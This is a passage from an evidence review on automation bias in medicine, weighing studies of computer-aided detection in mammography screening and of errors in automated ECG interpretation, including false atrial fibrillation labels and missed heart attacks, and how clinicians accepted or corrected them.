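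Copying the written diagnosis would have earned full marks, so physicians lost a fifth of the available points by not fully accepting it. Like the emergency doctors of 2001, they neglected good advice. When the software is wrong, a written diagnosis seems likely to do more damage than a mark, since a mark leaves the doctor to work out the diagnosis. The experiment included no wrong advice, so it could not test this.

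A preregistered follow-up with 58 physicians also tested only support that was always correct. Accuracy was 57% without help and between 70% and 78% with the four forms of support, according to *AI-Supported Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, OwnYourAI's summary of the study.

Two registered experiments use real AI systems and could come closer to showing how wrong advice affects readers. In one, *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* (AEA RCT Registry), physicians and medical students look for heart attacks on ECGs, first alone and then with an AI's predictions. The researchers randomly assign them to see the predictions with or without explanations, and measure how closely they follow the AI and how accurate they are.

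The other study, led by the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, concerns software that suggests to a specialist that an ECG is normal. BiotechHunter's *Evaluation of Clinical Intelligence Support to Reduce Errors in Normal ECGs* lists 710 planned participants. A false "normal" could cause omission errors, which Southern and Arnsten did not test.

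## CAD in American and British screening practice

Experiments have shown that readers using CAD can miss cancers that the software leaves unmarked, but experiments cannot measure how often this happens in ordinary screening. The best evidence on that comes from the records of American clinics, where CAD became routine during the 2000s. A trial in England instead tested the software as a substitute for a second reader.

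### How CAD spread in the United States

The FDA approved CAD in 1998 based on laboratory studies in which researchers ran the software on selected mammograms and counted the cancers it marked. *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*, a 2004 editorial by Elmore and Carney, described the challenge of moving from such "retrospective, enriched test situations" to screening in practice.

In 2001, American radiologists read fewer than 5% of screening mammograms with CAD, as Lehman, Wellman and colleagues report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of the screening mammograms of women on Medicare. By 2015 they were using it for more than 90% of all American mammograms, according to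 NEJM Clinician, a journal digest for doctors.

Medicare paid about $7 each time a radiologist used CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the national cost at over $400 million a year. Their other figures work out to about 26 million screening mammograms a year with CAD, which would make the average payment around $15.

In 2007 the insurers UnitedHealthcare and ODS Companies were considering cuts to their CAD payments, as Madden Yee reported in *CAD vs. radiologist second reads*. In 2015 the family physician Joshua Fenton argued that Medicare should stop covering CAD, according to Imaging Technology News' *Editorial responds to study finding computed-aided detection did not improve* (2015). In 2017 new American billing codes made CAD part of the mammogram fee, so clinics could still use the software but no longer earned extra for it.

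### More recalls, but hardly more cancers

Fenton, of the University of California, Davis, led three large studies of CAD in practice. The first, from 2007, covered 429,345 screening mammograms at 43 facilities in three states. CAD's advocates pointed out at the time that only seven of the facilities used CAD and that radiologists read only 7% of the mammograms with it. Madden Yee describes the outcry in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*.

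After those seven facilities introduced CAD, their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. About three more women had a biopsy for every 1,000 screened. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 women screened. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women in the CAD period had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

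Commission errors by radiologists would lead to extra recalls of healthy women. But such recalls are only indirect evidence of these errors, because the records don't show whether each recall followed a prompt.

The mix of cancers that radiologists found also changed, with 34% more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to a milk duct, and 12% fewer invasive cancers. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but DCIS made up a significantly larger share of the cancers found. DCIS often appears as calcifications, which CAD marks better than masses. Radiologists who relied on the prompts would be expected to find more of the cancers that CAD marks well and fewer of those it marks badly.

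The American College of Radiology defended CAD in a 2007 statement. It said that accuracy had fallen because of false positives, not because radiologists had found fewer cancers, and that newer software might do better. It also objected that the study could not show how many cancers radiologists would have missed without CAD.

Fenton's second study, from 2011, was much larger, covering 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006 in seven states (Madden Yee, 2011, *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*). Of the 90 centres, 25 used CAD, for an average of 27.5 months. At those centres, recall rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician.

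That is five more recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 31 in the first study. Radiologists may have become better at dismissing false prompts, the software may have improved, or the seven facilities in the first study may have been unusual.

Critics of the 2011 study told Madden Yee that its data were out of date and came from film mammograms. The radiologist Michael Linver found it "hard to believe" that the average radiologist got no benefit from current CAD. Wendie Berg, a radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, took the study as a warning that "we may be getting complacent as CAD has gotten better." Berg wondered whether radiologists had stopped following up subtle masses and asymmetries as they should, even though they knew CAD was worse at marking these than calcifications. That would be automation bias, but Berg had not tested this possible explanation.

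The third study, *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (2013), used Medicare data on 409,459 mammograms of 163,099 women aged 67 to 89. Women screened with CAD had more DCIS diagnosed but no more invasive cancer. Their invasive cancers were found at earlier stages on average. Women without cancer had more follow-up tests if their clinic used CAD.

Finding more DCIS isn't clearly good for women of this age. Some DCIS would never have caused harm in a woman's lifetime, and treating it harms her without any benefit. Fenton and colleagues, quoted in The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer doctors, warned that many of these lesions "may be overdiagnosed, particularly in an older population". They also estimated that using CAD for every screening mammogram would cost Medicare more than $67 million a year, adding about 7% to its spending on mammography screening.

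### Half a million digital mammograms with CAD

Lehman and colleagues answered several objections to Fenton's work by using only digital mammograms, taken from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists read 495,818 of these with CAD and 129,807 without it. The data came from five regional registries and covered 323,973 women aged 40 to 89, 271 radiologists and 66 facilities. The researchers linked the mammograms to cancer registries and identified 3,159 cancers diagnosed within a year of a screen and before the next one.

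| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 screens | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DCIS detected per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity of the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
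| Specificity of the same 107 radiologists | 90.7% | 89.6% |

CAD improved neither sensitivity nor specificity. Radiologists recalled slightly fewer women with CAD than without it, so the extra recalls in Fenton's studies did not recur. The only significant difference between the two full groups in the table is that radiologists detected more DCIS with CAD, about one extra case for every 4,000 women screened.

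The result stayed the same when Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with the software, so lack of practice with CAD does not explain it. They also found no benefit for women of any particular age or breast density. In a further analysis that allowed for radiologists' different thresholds for recall, accuracy was significantly better without CAD. The area under the curve, over the range of false-positive rates seen in practice, was 0.88 without CAD and 0.84 with it.

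The most worrying figures come from the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without. They missed 16.7% of cancers with CAD and 10.4% without it. After adjustment for differences between the women, a radiologist's odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). If that were the true effect of the software, it would cause one extra missed cancer for about every 3,100 women screened.

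The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's average rate. They would have missed about 24 of these cancers, compared with about 38 at the miss rate they had with CAD. The apparent harm therefore depends on a difference of about 14 cancers, and the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Lehman and colleagues call this a subgroup finding that readers should interpret with caution.

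### Can deference to CAD explain the missed cancers?

The study did not assign women or radiologists to CAD at random. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might have used it more for women whose mammograms were hard to read. The 107 radiologists worked at some sites with CAD and at others without it, so comparing their two sets of readings also partly compares clinics. The analysis of these radiologists adjusted for each woman's age, ethnicity and time since her last mammogram but, unlike the main analysis, not for region or year.

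In the CAD group, 73% of women had had a mammogram a year earlier, compared with 57.5% of the other group, although Lehman and colleagues describe the two groups as similar in the time since their last mammogram. Cancers are harder to find when the gap between mammograms is that short. In Fenton's 2007 data, radiologists detected 77% of cancers in women last screened about a year before and 88% in women last screened about two years before.

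This imbalance could have made CAD look worse, but probably not by much. The odds ratio for detecting a cancer with CAD was 0.83 based on the raw counts for the full groups, and 0.81 after adjusting for the time since the last mammogram and other differences.

The formula for weighing the gain on prompted cancers against the loss on unprompted ones gives a rough check on whether automation bias could explain the two-point drop in overall sensitivity. *Screening mammograms* (2006), a study of 21,349 mammograms, found that CAD marked about three-quarters of the cancers. At that rate, if correct prompts brought no gain, sensitivity for the unmarked cancers would have to fall by about 8 points to produce the drop. That is close to the seven-point loss that Taplin's group measured in Seattle.

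The drop of 6.3 points among the 107 radiologists would require a loss of about 25 points on the unmarked cancers, or more if correct prompts helped with the marked ones. Such a loss is possible, since English readers in the experiment with Lunit's AI lost 32 points on cancers chosen because that software had missed them. It seems more likely that chance or differences between clinics exaggerated the 6.3-point drop.

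Even the smaller drop is consistent with automation bias but does not prove it, because the registries did not record which cancers CAD had marked. Deference to CAD should lower sensitivity only for unmarked cancers, whereas harder cases or weaker readers would lower it for marked ones too. Researchers could test this by running the same software on mammograms that radiologists had already read without it, then comparing sensitivity with and without CAD separately for marked and unmarked cancers.

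Some radiologists blamed CAD's poor results on the opposite habit, ignoring correct marks. Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist in Rochester, New York, thought that experts did this because they had usually made up their minds before switching CAD on, according to AuntMinnie's *Ignoring breast CAD detections cuts sensitivity*. Cole and colleagues' experiment supports this view, since their radiologists seldom changed a rating after seeing the prompts. Ignoring correct marks could explain why CAD brought no benefit, but not a fall in sensitivity, because it cannot make a radiologist worse than one with no CAD.

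### The case for CAD

In 2009 the journal *Radiology* published two opposing articles on CAD, one after the other. Robyn Birdwell argued that the preponderance of evidence supported it. Philpotts, in *Can Computer-aided Detection Be Detrimental to Mammographic Interpretation?*, called it a "presently imperfect system" and advised caution. Lehman and colleagues list Birdwell's article among those taking the most optimistic view, that CAD raises sensitivity by 20%.

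That figure comes from a 2001 study by Freer and Ulissey of 12,860 women at a clinic in Plano, Texas. A radiologist first read each mammogram without CAD, then immediately looked at the prompts and reconsidered. The clinic found 49 cancers. According to CancerNetwork, an oncology news site, the radiologist and CAD both detected 32 of them, the radiologist alone detected 9, and the radiologist found the other 8 only after seeing the prompts. CAD therefore increased the number of cancers detected from 41 to 49.

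In Freer and Ulissey's study, the recall rate rose modestly, from 6.5% to 7.7%, or about 19 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. The share of cancers found at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%. Fenton's 2007 study estimated about 157 extra recalls for each extra cancer.

Other studies with this design, known as sequential reading, found smaller gains. In *Screening mammograms*, prompts added 8 cancers to the 105 that radiologists had already found, an increase of 7.6%. A study of 8,682 women at Stanford found an increase of 7.4%, according to the software's manufacturer in AuntMinnie's *Paper: R2 CAD boosts cancer detection*. DOTmed reports that Meredith Noble of the ECRI Institute, which reviews medical technology, concluded from seven studies with 392,015 women that CAD catches some cancers a single radiologist would miss.

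In sequential reading, the same radiologist judges the same mammogram with and without the prompts, so differences between clinics or women cannot distort the result. But radiologists may look less carefully at first because they know CAD will follow. Like Cole and colleagues' experiment, sequential reading cannot detect this effect, since the study counts the weakened first reading as the radiologist's unaided performance.

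Suppose the Plano radiologists would have found 45 cancers if they had never had CAD, but found only 41 at first because they expected help. CAD would still appear to have added 8 cancers, for a total of 49, when the true gain was 4.

In a 2011 talk, Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, accepted that radiologists might pay less attention on their first look, before they see the CAD output (AuntMinnieEurope, *CARS: Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies*, 2011). He added that the bias could also be in the opposite direction, because radiologists who know that colleagues will read about their results may try extra hard not to miss anything CAD might find. The published studies do not show which bias is stronger. Nishikawa praised a study by Fiona Gilbert's group in which a small fraction of cases came without any CAD output. Readers knew this could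 happen, so they could not rely on the software to catch what they overlooked.

Nishikawa was much more critical of studies that compare detection rates before and after a clinic adopts CAD. Suppose 100 new cancers appear each year and radiologists miss 20, all of which they find at the next screen. Each year there are 120 cancers to find, the 100 new ones and the 20 missed the year before, and radiologists find 100. If CAD halves the number of misses, radiologists find 110 cancers in the first year and miss 10. The next year there are only 110 to find, and radiologists again miss 10, so they find 100, the same number as before CAD.

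In this example, CAD finds some cancers a year earlier every year, but the detection rate rises only in the first year. Nishikawa concluded that researchers comparing periods should look at the size and stage of the cancers rather than the detection rate. In a pooled analysis of seven sequential studies, sensitivity rose by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%. Both are relative changes, so a recall rate of 10% would rise to about 11.2%.

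Levman (2013) argues in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that researchers measuring sensitivity normally count a cancer as missed only if a doctor diagnoses it within about a year of a negative screen. If a radiologist overlooks a slow-growing cancer and finds it at the next screen, researchers count the first reading as correct.

Levman gives the example of a screening centre that finds 800 cancers while another 200 come to light after negative screens, for a sensitivity of 80%. CAD then helps it find 100 more that it would otherwise have found only at a later screen. Measured sensitivity rises to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. But the centre was already missing those 100 cancers before CAD, so its true sensitivity then was 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%. CAD therefore raised sensitivity by about nine points, but the measured increase is less than two.

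In Lehman and colleagues' study, radiologists detected about a quarter more DCIS with CAD, but their measured sensitivity for it was no higher (93.2% compared with 94.3%). The likely reason is that overlooked DCIS is seldom discovered within a year, so missing it would have barely lowered the measured sensitivity of clinics without CAD.

Levman also suggests that the same bias may explain why sensitivity in Fenton's 2011 study was lower with CAD than at facilities without it, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. In Levman's own example, measured sensitivity still rises when CAD is introduced, though by less than it should, so the bias can hide a benefit but can't make it look like a loss.

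Interval cancers, which come to light between screens, are a better test of both arguments, because they should become rarer if CAD helps radiologists find cancers earlier. In Lehman and colleagues' data they were slightly more common with CAD, at 0.76 per 1,000 screens compared with 0.62 without it. After adjustment, the results are compatible with anything from 13% lower to 50% higher odds with CAD, so a small benefit is possible, but there is no sign of one. The 2013 Medicare study supports Nishikawa's view better, because invasive cancers were found at an earlier stage with CAD, though women whose clinics had CAD may have differed in other ways.

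Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, it would detect only about one more cancer for every 1,000 women screened, and radiologists would have to pick out that one correct prompt from thousands of false ones.

### One reader with CAD or two readers

In Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram, researchers asked whether CAD could replace one of them. After their early experiments with ImageChecker, Taylor and colleagues concluded that they had not made the case for CAD in the national screening programme. They thought readers might use the prompts better with more time to get used to them, and called for evaluations of CAD in routine use.

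Gilbert and colleagues then ran CADET II, a trial at three English centres, and reported it in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). They randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both. Of every 30 women, 28 were assigned to both, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same mammograms.

Among the 227 cancers in that group, double reading found 199 (87.7%) and a single reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). The two methods did not find exactly the same cancers. They must have had at least 170 in common, but double reading could have found up to 29 that the single reader with CAD missed, and the single reader up to 28 that double reading missed. The single reader with CAD recalled 3.9% of women and the two readers 3.4%, a difference of five women per 1,000. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that a single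 reader with CAD could be an alternative to double reading.

This result is much better for CAD than the American ones, but the trial compared a single reader using CAD with two readers. No group had a single reader without CAD, so the trial cannot show whether the software improved a single reader's performance. A single reader with CAD would also have matched two readers if neither CAD nor the second reader had added much.

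Conditions in the trial also differed from those in American clinics. Its readers recalled fewer than 4% of women, whereas American radiologists recalled about 9%, so there may have been more decisions in the trial that a prompt could change. Nearly all the women also had double reading, so their care did not depend on one reader with a computer, as care did in most of the United States.

Matthew Gromet made a similar comparison in Charlotte, North Carolina. According to Imaging Technology News, he reviewed 231,221 screening mammograms, of which radiologists had read 118,808 alone with CAD and the rest in pairs. Levman reports a 9% advantage for CAD over a single reader. But the single readers in this comparison were the first of two, and presumably knew that a colleague would look next. If that made them less careful, the comparison overstates the benefit of CAD in the same way that sequential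 reading does.

In the Swedish review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) judged the evidence insufficient to show that one reader with CAD is at least as accurate as two. They looked through 1,049 abstracts and found only one study, CADET II, of even moderate quality.

Before the CADET II results came out, *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) pooled ten studies of CAD and 17 of double reading, comparing each method with a single unaided reader. The 95% confidence intervals below are for odds ratios, so a figure above 1 means an increase.

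| Compared with a single reader | Cancer detection | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Single reader with CAD | 0.96 to 1.13 | 1.09 to 1.12 |
| Double reading with arbitration of disagreements | 1.02 to 1.15 | 0.92 to 0.96 |

Double reading with arbitration significantly increased detection and CAD did not, but the two intervals overlap almost completely, so this is weak evidence that a second reader finds more cancers than CAD does. The difference in recall is much clearer. Taylor and Potts saw "strong grounds" for preferring double reading with arbitration, but their full paper, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, concludes only that the evidence for double reading is stronger.

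Nishikawa rejected this analysis because it combined sequential studies with comparisons of clinics before and after they adopted CAD, and he thought reviewers should ignore the before-and-after comparisons. His objection applies mainly to cancer detection, since the sequential studies he selected also showed that recalls rose with CAD, by about 12%.

The opposite effects on recall probably arise because arbitration can prevent recalls, while CAD, if readers use it as intended, can only add them. When two readers disagree, arbitration gives one a chance to persuade the other not to recall a healthy woman.

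## Wrong ECG statements in patient records

Researchers can learn more from ECG records than from the American mammography records about whether clinicians adopted a computer's errors, because hospitals and clinics often store the computer statement with the tracing. Experts can reread old tracings to find the false statements, then check the patients' notes to see whether the physician corrected them and what treatment followed.

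### How often the software is wrong

In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) report that software misread about 39% of the ECGs of 526 Polish adults with cardiovascular complaints. Specially trained medical students read each tracing, and two cardiologists then checked their readings without seeing the computer statement.

The rate is high partly because a single missed or false finding was enough for an ECG to count as misread. Kraik and colleagues analysed 193 of the misread ECGs in detail. The software had missed something on 112 of them and reported something false on 111, so it did both on about 30. For an 85-year-old man whose heartbeat was controlled by a pacemaker, it reported a conduction block and atrial flutter, a fast, regular rhythm of the upper chambers. Errors about ischemia, which matter most in an emergency, were less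 common. The software missed signs of ischemia in 43 patients (8% of everyone tested) and falsely reported it in 31 (6%).

An older study in New York counted only heart rhythm errors and found a much lower rate. Cardiologists at the hospital had to revise 13.2% of the computer's rhythm statements on 4,297 consecutive recordings (NewYork-Presbyterian, 2005). Nearly half of the errors concerned 343 patients with pacemakers, mainly because the software failed to recognise the pacemaker's tiny electrical signal. Among the other patients, the rate was 7.8%.

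Error rates therefore depend heavily on who the patients are. McLaren (2022), an emergency physician in Toronto, cites a study in which software correctly identified 95% of normal rhythms but only 53.5% of others. At that accuracy, it would misread the rhythm of about 7% of patients in a clinic where one in 20 has an abnormal rhythm, and about 22% on a ward where eight in 20 do. In the Polish study, the software also made more errors with older people, misreading 46% of the ECGs of those aged 60 or over and 32% of those of younger people.

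The choice of denominator can change the rate even more. For *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012) collected 10,279 ECGs at a Korean hospital. The software reported atrial fibrillation on 938 of them and was wrong on 98 of those, which is 10% of its atrial fibrillation statements but only 1% of all the ECGs. It also missed atrial fibrillation on 119 ECGs, or 12% of those that showed it. A physician reading an ECG marked "atrial fibrillation" needs the 10% figure, because the 1% figure would make the software look far more reliable than it is in that situation.

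### Twelve patients on unneeded anticoagulants

In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) traced false computer statements through to patients' treatment. They studied Region Kronoberg in southern Sweden, where all 31 primary care centres use the same ECG system and share an archive. In the first half of 2016, the centres recorded ECGs from 13,011 patients, and the software reported atrial fibrillation or flutter in 988 adults, whose average age was 78.

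Two experienced readers reassessed one ECG for each of these patients, and a heart-rhythm specialist joined them when the statement looked wrong. They concluded that 89 patients (9%) had neither atrial fibrillation nor atrial flutter. Statements of atrial flutter were false much more often (27 of 80) than statements of atrial fibrillation (62 of 908).

The primary care physician's own reading was in the notes of 77 of the 89 patients. Physicians had corrected the computer's error in 41 cases and accepted it in 36 (47%). Twelve patients then started anticoagulants, drugs that reduce blood clotting, for a condition they did not have.

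A hypothetical patient who combines the most common circumstances in the study is a woman in her late seventies who comes for a routine blood pressure check. She has no palpitations, but the centre records an ECG. Her heart rhythm is normal except for a few premature beats, which make the spacing between beats uneven. Atrial fibrillation also makes the spacing uneven, but it removes the P wave that comes before each normal beat. Her P waves are small, so the software probably fails to detect them and, because the rhythm is uneven, prints a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation.

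Her physician could catch the error by looking for P waves. If the physician accepts the statement instead, prescribing an anticoagulant is reasonable, because atrial fibrillation can cause strokes and older patients who have it often need the drug. This woman would take on the risk of bleeding without the expected protection against stroke. In Sweden she would then go to an anticoagulation clinic, where someone else might notice the mistake. Five of the 12 patients got the right diagnosis there or at another follow-up, and Lindow and colleagues report no correction for the other seven.

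None of the 12 had a major bleed, but that is little reassurance. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds for every 100 patients treated for a year, which would mean about one every two or three years in a group of 12.

Because of the false diagnoses, physicians also sent ten patients to an emergency department and five for an ultrasound scan of the heart. They referred one for cardioversion, a procedure to restore a normal heart rhythm.

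In nine cases the physician asked a cardiologist for an opinion, and the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis every time. Physicians accepted the false statement in 36 (53%) of the other 68 cases. The physicians who asked for help presumably already doubted the computer, so the nine cases do not show that a cardiologist would catch every error.

### The same error in hospitals

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) traced false ECG statements of atrial fibrillation in hospital patients.

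| | Swedish primary care (Lindow and colleagues) | Hospital patients (Bogun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the software labelled | 988 | 1,085 |
| Patients with a false label | 89 (9%) | 382 (35%) |
| Errors the physician let stand | 36 of 77 (47%) | 92 of 382 (24%) |
| Patients given unneeded drugs | 12 (anticoagulants) | 39 (anticoagulants or rhythm drugs) |

The hospital physicians corrected a larger share of the errors, but they had many more errors to correct. Uncorrected errors led to unneeded drugs about as often in both studies, for 12 of 36 patients in Sweden and 39 of 92 in the hospital study.

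Bogun and colleagues also give the hospital software's error rate per ECG as 19%, because 442 of its 2,298 labels were wrong. Patients who really had atrial fibrillation probably had more ECGs each, which would have added many correct labels to the total. Lindow and colleagues counted one ECG per patient, so their 9% is better compared with the hospital's 35%, although the 35% includes every patient with at least one false label.

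Of the 92 hospital patients whose physicians did not correct the error, nearly all had unnecessary tests, and 43 received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation. This form of the condition comes and goes, so a later ECG with a normal rhythm can't disprove the diagnosis. Lindow and colleagues warn that such a label tends to "stick" and can affect a patient's care for years.

The Korean physicians left a much smaller share of errors uncorrected, 17 of 217 (7.8%), but some of the gap between Korea and Sweden comes from how the researchers counted. Bae and colleagues also counted an error as corrected if the software got a repeat ECG right, and they included missed atrial fibrillation as well as false reports of it.

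Some of it may also reflect training. Lindow and colleagues point out that primary care physicians cover too many subjects to be expected to have deep expertise in ECGs, and that several of the false statements were hard to spot. They cite an earlier experiment with simulated cases in which only 24% of physicians corrected one false rhythm statement and 10% corrected another. The Swedish physicians were fairly vigilant by comparison.

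### Why an acceptance rate does not measure automation bias

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared computer statements with the physicians' final reports for 159,630 ECGs from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, dated 2011 to 2023. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports and accepted the rest word for word.

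Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years' experience changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years' experience changed 28.4%. The difference between the first two groups fits the idea that less experienced physicians defer more to the computer, but the rate did not rise steadily with experience. The less experienced physicians may also have done more of their reading in later years, when the software was newer and all physicians changed a smaller share of reports.

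Physicians changed 42.2% of reports in 2011–12 and 18.4% in 2023, though the rate did not fall in every period. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the software improved, which seems likely. But physicians would also change fewer reports if they had grown complacent. The records don't show which happened, because nobody checked whether the computer or the physician was right.

Even when two physicians read the same ECGs, they can have the same acceptance rate although one misses more of the computer's errors. Suppose the computer is wrong on 20 statements out of 100. One physician corrects all 20, while another corrects ten, misses ten and rewords ten that were already right. Both accept 80% of the statements, but the second leaves ten wrong statements in patient records. Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a change, so their method would give both physicians the same rate.

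The ten missed errors would not prove automation bias either, because the second physician might have made the same mistakes without a computer. In the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, the computer accounted for only about half of the false findings that residents shared with it. At that rate, computer statements would be responsible for about 18 of the 36 errors that the Swedish physicians let stand. This is a rough guess, since the two studies had different doctors and ECGs. A better estimate would require physicians to read a randomly chosen share of ECGs with the computer statement hidden.

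The Los Angeles figures also depend heavily on a few people. Eight physicians read about half of the ECGs, and Chiu and colleagues left out physicians who changed nearly every report. When physicians altered a report that contained "anterior infarct", a sign of damage from a heart attack, they removed that statement 44.6% of the time. The statement they added most often was "prolonged QT interval", a sign that the heart is slow to recover electrically between beats.

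The computer may still influence a specialist who checks the report later. McLaren cites a study of ECGs with false computer statements, in which cardiologists who were not involved in the patient's care were more likely to accept the statement and were less accurate as a result. By contrast, the Swedish cardiologists, who corrected every error, were answering a colleague's question about a particular patient.

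Clinicians with a specific decision to make can also disagree with the computer often. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Iftikhar, Bond and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,464 patients in Northern Ireland whom paramedics had referred for an emergency procedure to open a blocked artery, but whom the hospital had declined. None had a STEMI. The computer suggested a heart attack in 722 patients, and the specialist nurses who took the referrals disagreed in 380 of those cases. The nurses also suspected a heart attack in 292 patients for whom the computer had not suggested one. Overall, the nurses and the computer agreed in 54% of cases, and about 50% would be expected by chance.

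In Southern and Arnsten's experiment, a false report of ischemia made residents three times as likely to recommend such a procedure, but these 722 patients did not have the procedure. The sample excludes everyone the hospital accepted, including any patient who had the procedure because of a false alarm, so it makes the safeguard look better than it was. It also excludes patients in whom the nurse and the computer both correctly identified a heart attack, so the true rate of agreement was probably higher.

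### Heart attacks that the software missed

A missing diagnosis can do harm much faster than a false one, because heart muscle dies while an artery stays blocked. *The Comparison of Physician to Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms* (Mawri, Michaels and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 340 patients with a confirmed STEMI who had the emergency procedure. The software had missed the heart attack in 102 of them (30%).

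Until mid-2006, a triage nurse looked at each patient's first ECG. After that, an emergency physician read it within ten minutes. The median time from arrival to opening the artery fell from 113 to 85 minutes. But the median time to alert the treatment team fell only from 19 to 16 minutes, so most of the 28-minute gain probably came from later steps and may have had nothing to do with who read the ECG.

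In Toronto, physicians took longer to act when the software did not detect the heart attack. Taming the SRU's *EKG to Activation* describes how McLaren's group reviewed 177 emergency patients with a blocked or badly narrowed artery. The median time from the first ECG to the call for the treatment team was 6.5 minutes when the software had printed "STEMI" and 66 minutes when it had not.

Deference alone cannot explain a gap that large. The heart attacks that software misses are often subtle, and a physician working without a computer would also need longer to recognise them. Still, some of the delay was avoidable. *Sharing and Teaching Electrocardiograms to Minimize Infarction (STEMI)* (2021), from a later project by the same group, reports that the median time fell from 28 to 8 minutes after physicians began receiving weekly feedback on difficult cases. It also shows that the software had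 not improved in the meantime, since it labelled about half of the first ECGs "STEMI" in both years.

The wording of the computer statement probably matters too. Iftikhar and colleagues cite a study in which software detected only 58 of 100 STEMIs on ECGs recorded before the patient reached hospital. For the STEMIs it missed, it most often printed that the signal was too poor to interpret or that the ECG was abnormal but unconfirmed. Those statements give a physician more reason to look again than "normal" does.

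A computer reading of "normal" is usually right. Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG*, studied 2,275 patients at a Massachusetts emergency department whose ECGs the software had called "normal" or "otherwise normal". None had a STEMI or left hospital with a diagnosis of any other acute coronary disease. The researchers concluded that a physician could safely wait to read such ECGs until seeing the patient. They did not follow patients after the visit, so they would have missed a heart attack diagnosed at another hospital the next day.

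McLaren and colleagues started from patients with heart attacks and reached a more worrying conclusion. *Emergent Cath Lab Activations with “Normal” Computer ECG Interpretations* (Strunk, 2024) describes their review of seven years of emergency cases at two Toronto hospitals. Of 394 patients with a blocked or badly narrowed artery, 16 (4.1%) had a first ECG that the software labelled normal. The emergency physician recognised the problem at once in six of the 16. McLaren says in Kusterbeck's *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion* that those six got treatment faster.

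The two results are compatible. Suppose an emergency department records 10,000 ECGs and the software calls 4,000 of them normal, roughly the share at the Massachusetts hospital. If 100 of the patients have a blocked artery and 4% of those get a "normal" statement, then only four of the 4,000 "normal" statements are dangerously wrong. A sample of 2,275 "normal" statements would contain about two such cases on average, and none about one time in ten.

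The 4% may also be too low. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog points out that the Toronto review included only patients doctors had sent for emergency treatment. If a "normal" statement helped convince everyone that a patient could wait, that patient would not appear in the figures.

McLaren describes one such patient, a previously healthy 50-year-old whom a family doctor sent to an emergency department with chest pain on exertion. The software labelled the ECG normal, although it showed signs of a blockage in the main artery at the front of the heart. The physicians missed these signs and kept the patient under observation with repeated blood tests, which showed growing damage to the heart. They opened the artery, which was 99% blocked, 22 hours after the patient arrived, and by then the heart was pumping less strongly. McLaren does not say how much the computer statement influenced the physicians, and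 they might have missed the signs without it.

In some of these cases, the signs are clear enough for newer software to find. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* (Karim, Helseth and colleagues, 2025) describes 42 patients who had a heart attack from a blocked artery and at least one ECG that conventional software had called normal. A deep-learning program identified the heart attack on the first ECG in 34 of them (81%). Four of the "normal" ECGs met the standard criteria for STEMI. But the researchers included only cases in which an ECG expert had already recognised the signs, and one of the researchers works for the program's maker. They also did not test the program on healthy patients, so the result does not show how many false alarms it would raise.

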